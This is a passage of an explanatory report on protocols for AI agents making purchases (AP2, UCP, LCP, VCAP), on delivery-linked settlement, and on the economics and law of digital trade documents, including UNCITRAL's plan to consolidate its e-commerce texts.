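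### Which agent protocols do what

Agent protocols have no equivalent of the DCSA's framework. But many of them deal with different questions, so one purchase can use several.

| Question | Protocols |
|---|---|
| How does the money move? | x402, MPP, card networks |
| How does the agent place the order? | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) |
| Which agent is this? | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay |
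| What did the principal allow? | AP2, Verifiable Intent |
| Which terms applied? | Legal Context Protocol (LCP) |
| What happened? | AP2's receipts, Sello, logs built on SCITT |

UCP could handle the order for the sensors, AP2 the $60,000 limit, LCP the terms, and a transparency log the receipts. The records have to refer to one another, so the supplier's signed checkout should contain the hash of the terms.

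Other protocols duplicate one another. ACP and UCP both handle checkout, AP2 and Verifiable Intent both record signed spending limits, and the two card networks each have their own way of identifying agents. A shop that supports both options for each job has eight combinations to test.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix B* compares LCP with ten other protocols and concludes that LCP complements all of them. LCP's designers chose the features. Four of the table's ten rows concern terms and disputes, and LCP scores well in all four. The table has no row for receipts or proof of delivery, which LCP does not provide.

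Some of the appendix's entries are also doubtful. It lists AP2 as neither identifying terms by hash nor recording explicit acceptance, but an agent using AP2 signs a mandate containing the hash of the supplier's checkout, which covers any terms written there. It also lists Visa's protocol as providing consumer authorisation, although in that protocol the agent signs, not the customer. The appendix is a useful list of protocols, but a company choosing among them should read each specification.

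### Tying delivery to an AP2 mandate

AP2's receipts do not cover delivery. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes linking AP2 to a separate protocol, Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols (VCAP), which handles proof of delivery and settlement. The draft leaves the AP2 mandates unchanged and refers to them by their hashes.

1. The retailer and the supplier sign up to a VCAP agreement that contains the hashes of the mandates, a description of the goods and the rules for checking them.
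2. After delivery, a verifier inspects the sensors and signs a result. The signature covers the agreement, the link to the mandates, the result and the time.
3. VCAP issues a signed instruction to release the money, refund it, split it or hold it.
4. The payment processor checks the signature and the link to the mandates, confirms that nobody has used the instruction before, and carries it out if its own rules allow.

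If the verifier never replies, the money should stay on hold if the payment system allows it, and nobody may record the silence as a pass or a failure.

If the verifier finds 300 faulty sensors, the retailer should pay $42,500 for the 1,700 that work and get $7,500 back. The instruction would be marked "partial" and contain an amount, but the draft does not define whether that amount should be released or refunded. A processor that mistook the $7,500 refund for the amount to release would pay the supplier $35,000 too little, even though every signature was valid.

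Stone's draft also doesn't match version 0.2 of AP2. It refers to intent, cart and payment mandates, whereas version 0.2 has open and closed checkout mandates and payment mandates. Software that follows the draft requires the hash of a cart mandate, but a retailer using version 0.2 would have no mandate by that name. An earlier revision wrongly assumed that AP2 included rules for holding and releasing money, so Stone removed them. The draft now tells developers to fix the version of AP2 they support and to record how they computed each hash. These precautions prevent silent errors, but they may also prevent two companies using different versions of AP2 from using VCAP together.

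### Why early adopters gain little

The UK government's pilots suggest that electronic trade documents save money when every party can use them. techUK (2026) reports that participating businesses saved an average of £100 per shipment. UniSim, a small exporter of healthcare training technology, halved its administration time per shipment but cut its overall costs by only 2% (Basquill).

An early adopter may not get even these modest savings. Suppose an exporter sends 200 shipments a year and would pay £5,000 a year for software and training. If it saves £100 on each shipment that is digital from end to end, it breaks even at 50 such shipments, a quarter of its trade. If partners for only 5% of its shipments are ready, it saves £1,000 and has a net loss of £4,000. The exporter therefore has reason to wait, and its partners may too. McHugh and Savatherajan found that poor interoperability made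 new software feel like a "commercial gamble".

Garnizova and colleagues describe platforms as private businesses with no natural incentive to cooperate, whose customers face high switching costs. Pamela Mar, who runs the International Chamber of Commerce's Digital Standards Initiative, told Global Trade Review's *In profile* (2026) that the system "by design makes true scale difficult".

It is less clear whether banks could break the deadlock. An opinion column published by ICC in June 2026 argues that banks held back from platforms that might never reach critical mass, and that connected platforms will strengthen the case for investing. The experts interviewed by Garnizova and colleagues were more sceptical. They estimated that banks handle documents for only 10–15% of trade, and expected banks to follow buyers and sellers. They also doubted that digital documents would do much to help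 small firms borrow, because lenders look mainly at a customer's finances. This partly fits McHugh and Savatherajan's study, in which exporters cared more about courier fees and administrative time than about credit.

Agents can adopt a new record format more easily than shipping firms can, because a software vendor can add it once for all its customers and no single retailer has to pay for the whole change. But the vendor still has little reason to pay for records that may help the other side.

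### Compulsion, registries, insurers and rulebooks

Governments could make digital records compulsory, so that nobody has to move first. The UK research raised this option. McHugh and Savatherajan report that experts thought digital trade would reach critical mass only if governments and carriers required it, though their interviewees included developers of trade platforms, who would gain customers from such a rule. Garnizova and colleagues' experts thought compulsion suited China, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, but Western countries would need incentives.

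Aviation offers a precedent. Garnizova and colleagues credit a single resolution by IATA, the airlines' association, with making electronic air waybills normal across the industry. But air waybills, like road consignment notes, generally aren't documents of title. IATA could also set the rule for airlines, whereas a British law cannot require a foreign bank to accept a digital receipt.

A law requiring agents to use a particular protocol would be a mistake while AP2 is still renaming its mandates. UNCITRAL lists laws that prescribe a specific technology among the obstacles to digital trade. It would be better to require companies to keep certain evidence, such as a signed order and a copy of the terms, and let them choose the format.

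A central identity registry, which the UK research also raised, could list the warehouse's key so that the bank could confirm who had signed the receipt without knowing the local certificate authority. This would help small firms most, because they are little known abroad. The registry would not show that the sensors were in the warehouse or that the receipt had legal effect, and foreign banks and courts would have to accept it. It would also need quick updates whenever someone reported a stolen key.

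Insurers and card networks can act without a legislature. The P&I Clubs' approval influences carriers in every country because the carriers need insurance. Card networks could apply similar pressure by copying their chip-card rule, making a shop bear the loss if it accepted an agent's order without a valid mandate. This looks like the quickest remedy for ordinary purchases by agents. However, the networks would write the rules to suit themselves and their member banks, and the rules would not cover payments made outside the networks, such as x402 transfers in digital dollars.

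Contract rulebooks are the most practical substitute where the law is missing, and the DCSA's annex shows that competing platforms can agree on one. At a UNCITRAL colloquium in January 2026, participants warned that platforms' contracts can allocate risks differently from established trade law and that small firms may struggle to join the dominant systems. A rulebook is usually enough when an agent buys office chairs, but a bank that lends against a warehouse receipt needs a statute.

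### UNCITRAL's single text

UNCITRAL has produced six texts on electronic commerce since 1996, and they do not always match. For example, it has rewritten its rule on electronic signatures several times, so a country that enacts several of the texts may end up with different tests for the same signature. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) published an outline of a single text that would combine all six.

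If the bank's country enacted such a law, its courts could not reject the warehouse receipt merely because it was electronic or came from abroad. They would have to recognise the warehouse's signature service if it was at least substantially as reliable as a domestic one. The law would also attribute an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. UNCITRAL suggests extending that rule beyond contracts, which could cover an agent that files a customs declaration.

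Uptake of the existing texts suggests this could take a long time. UNCITRAL's 2025 study cites a database in which 42 trade agreements refer to consistency with the 1996 model law, and 28 of them make it binding. Only 13 contain a provision on electronic transferable records, and two of those are binding.

The project is at an early stage. UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session* reports that the commission decided in July 2026 to work on consolidating the texts and supporting paperless trade. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) describes support from states but considers it too early to settle the form. ICLRC is a Russian research centre that attended as an observer, and Russia helped to initiate the project. For paperless trade, the options include guidance, a model law and a convention, and only a convention would bind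 the states that joined it. The working group that would probably review the combined text was still working on contracts for supplying data, the subject of a paper for its October session, UNCITRAL's *The "passive" provision of data* (2026).

The commission also asked its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute to develop model contract terms for automated contracting. The retailer and the supplier could adopt those terms as soon as they are ready, without waiting for either country to legislate.
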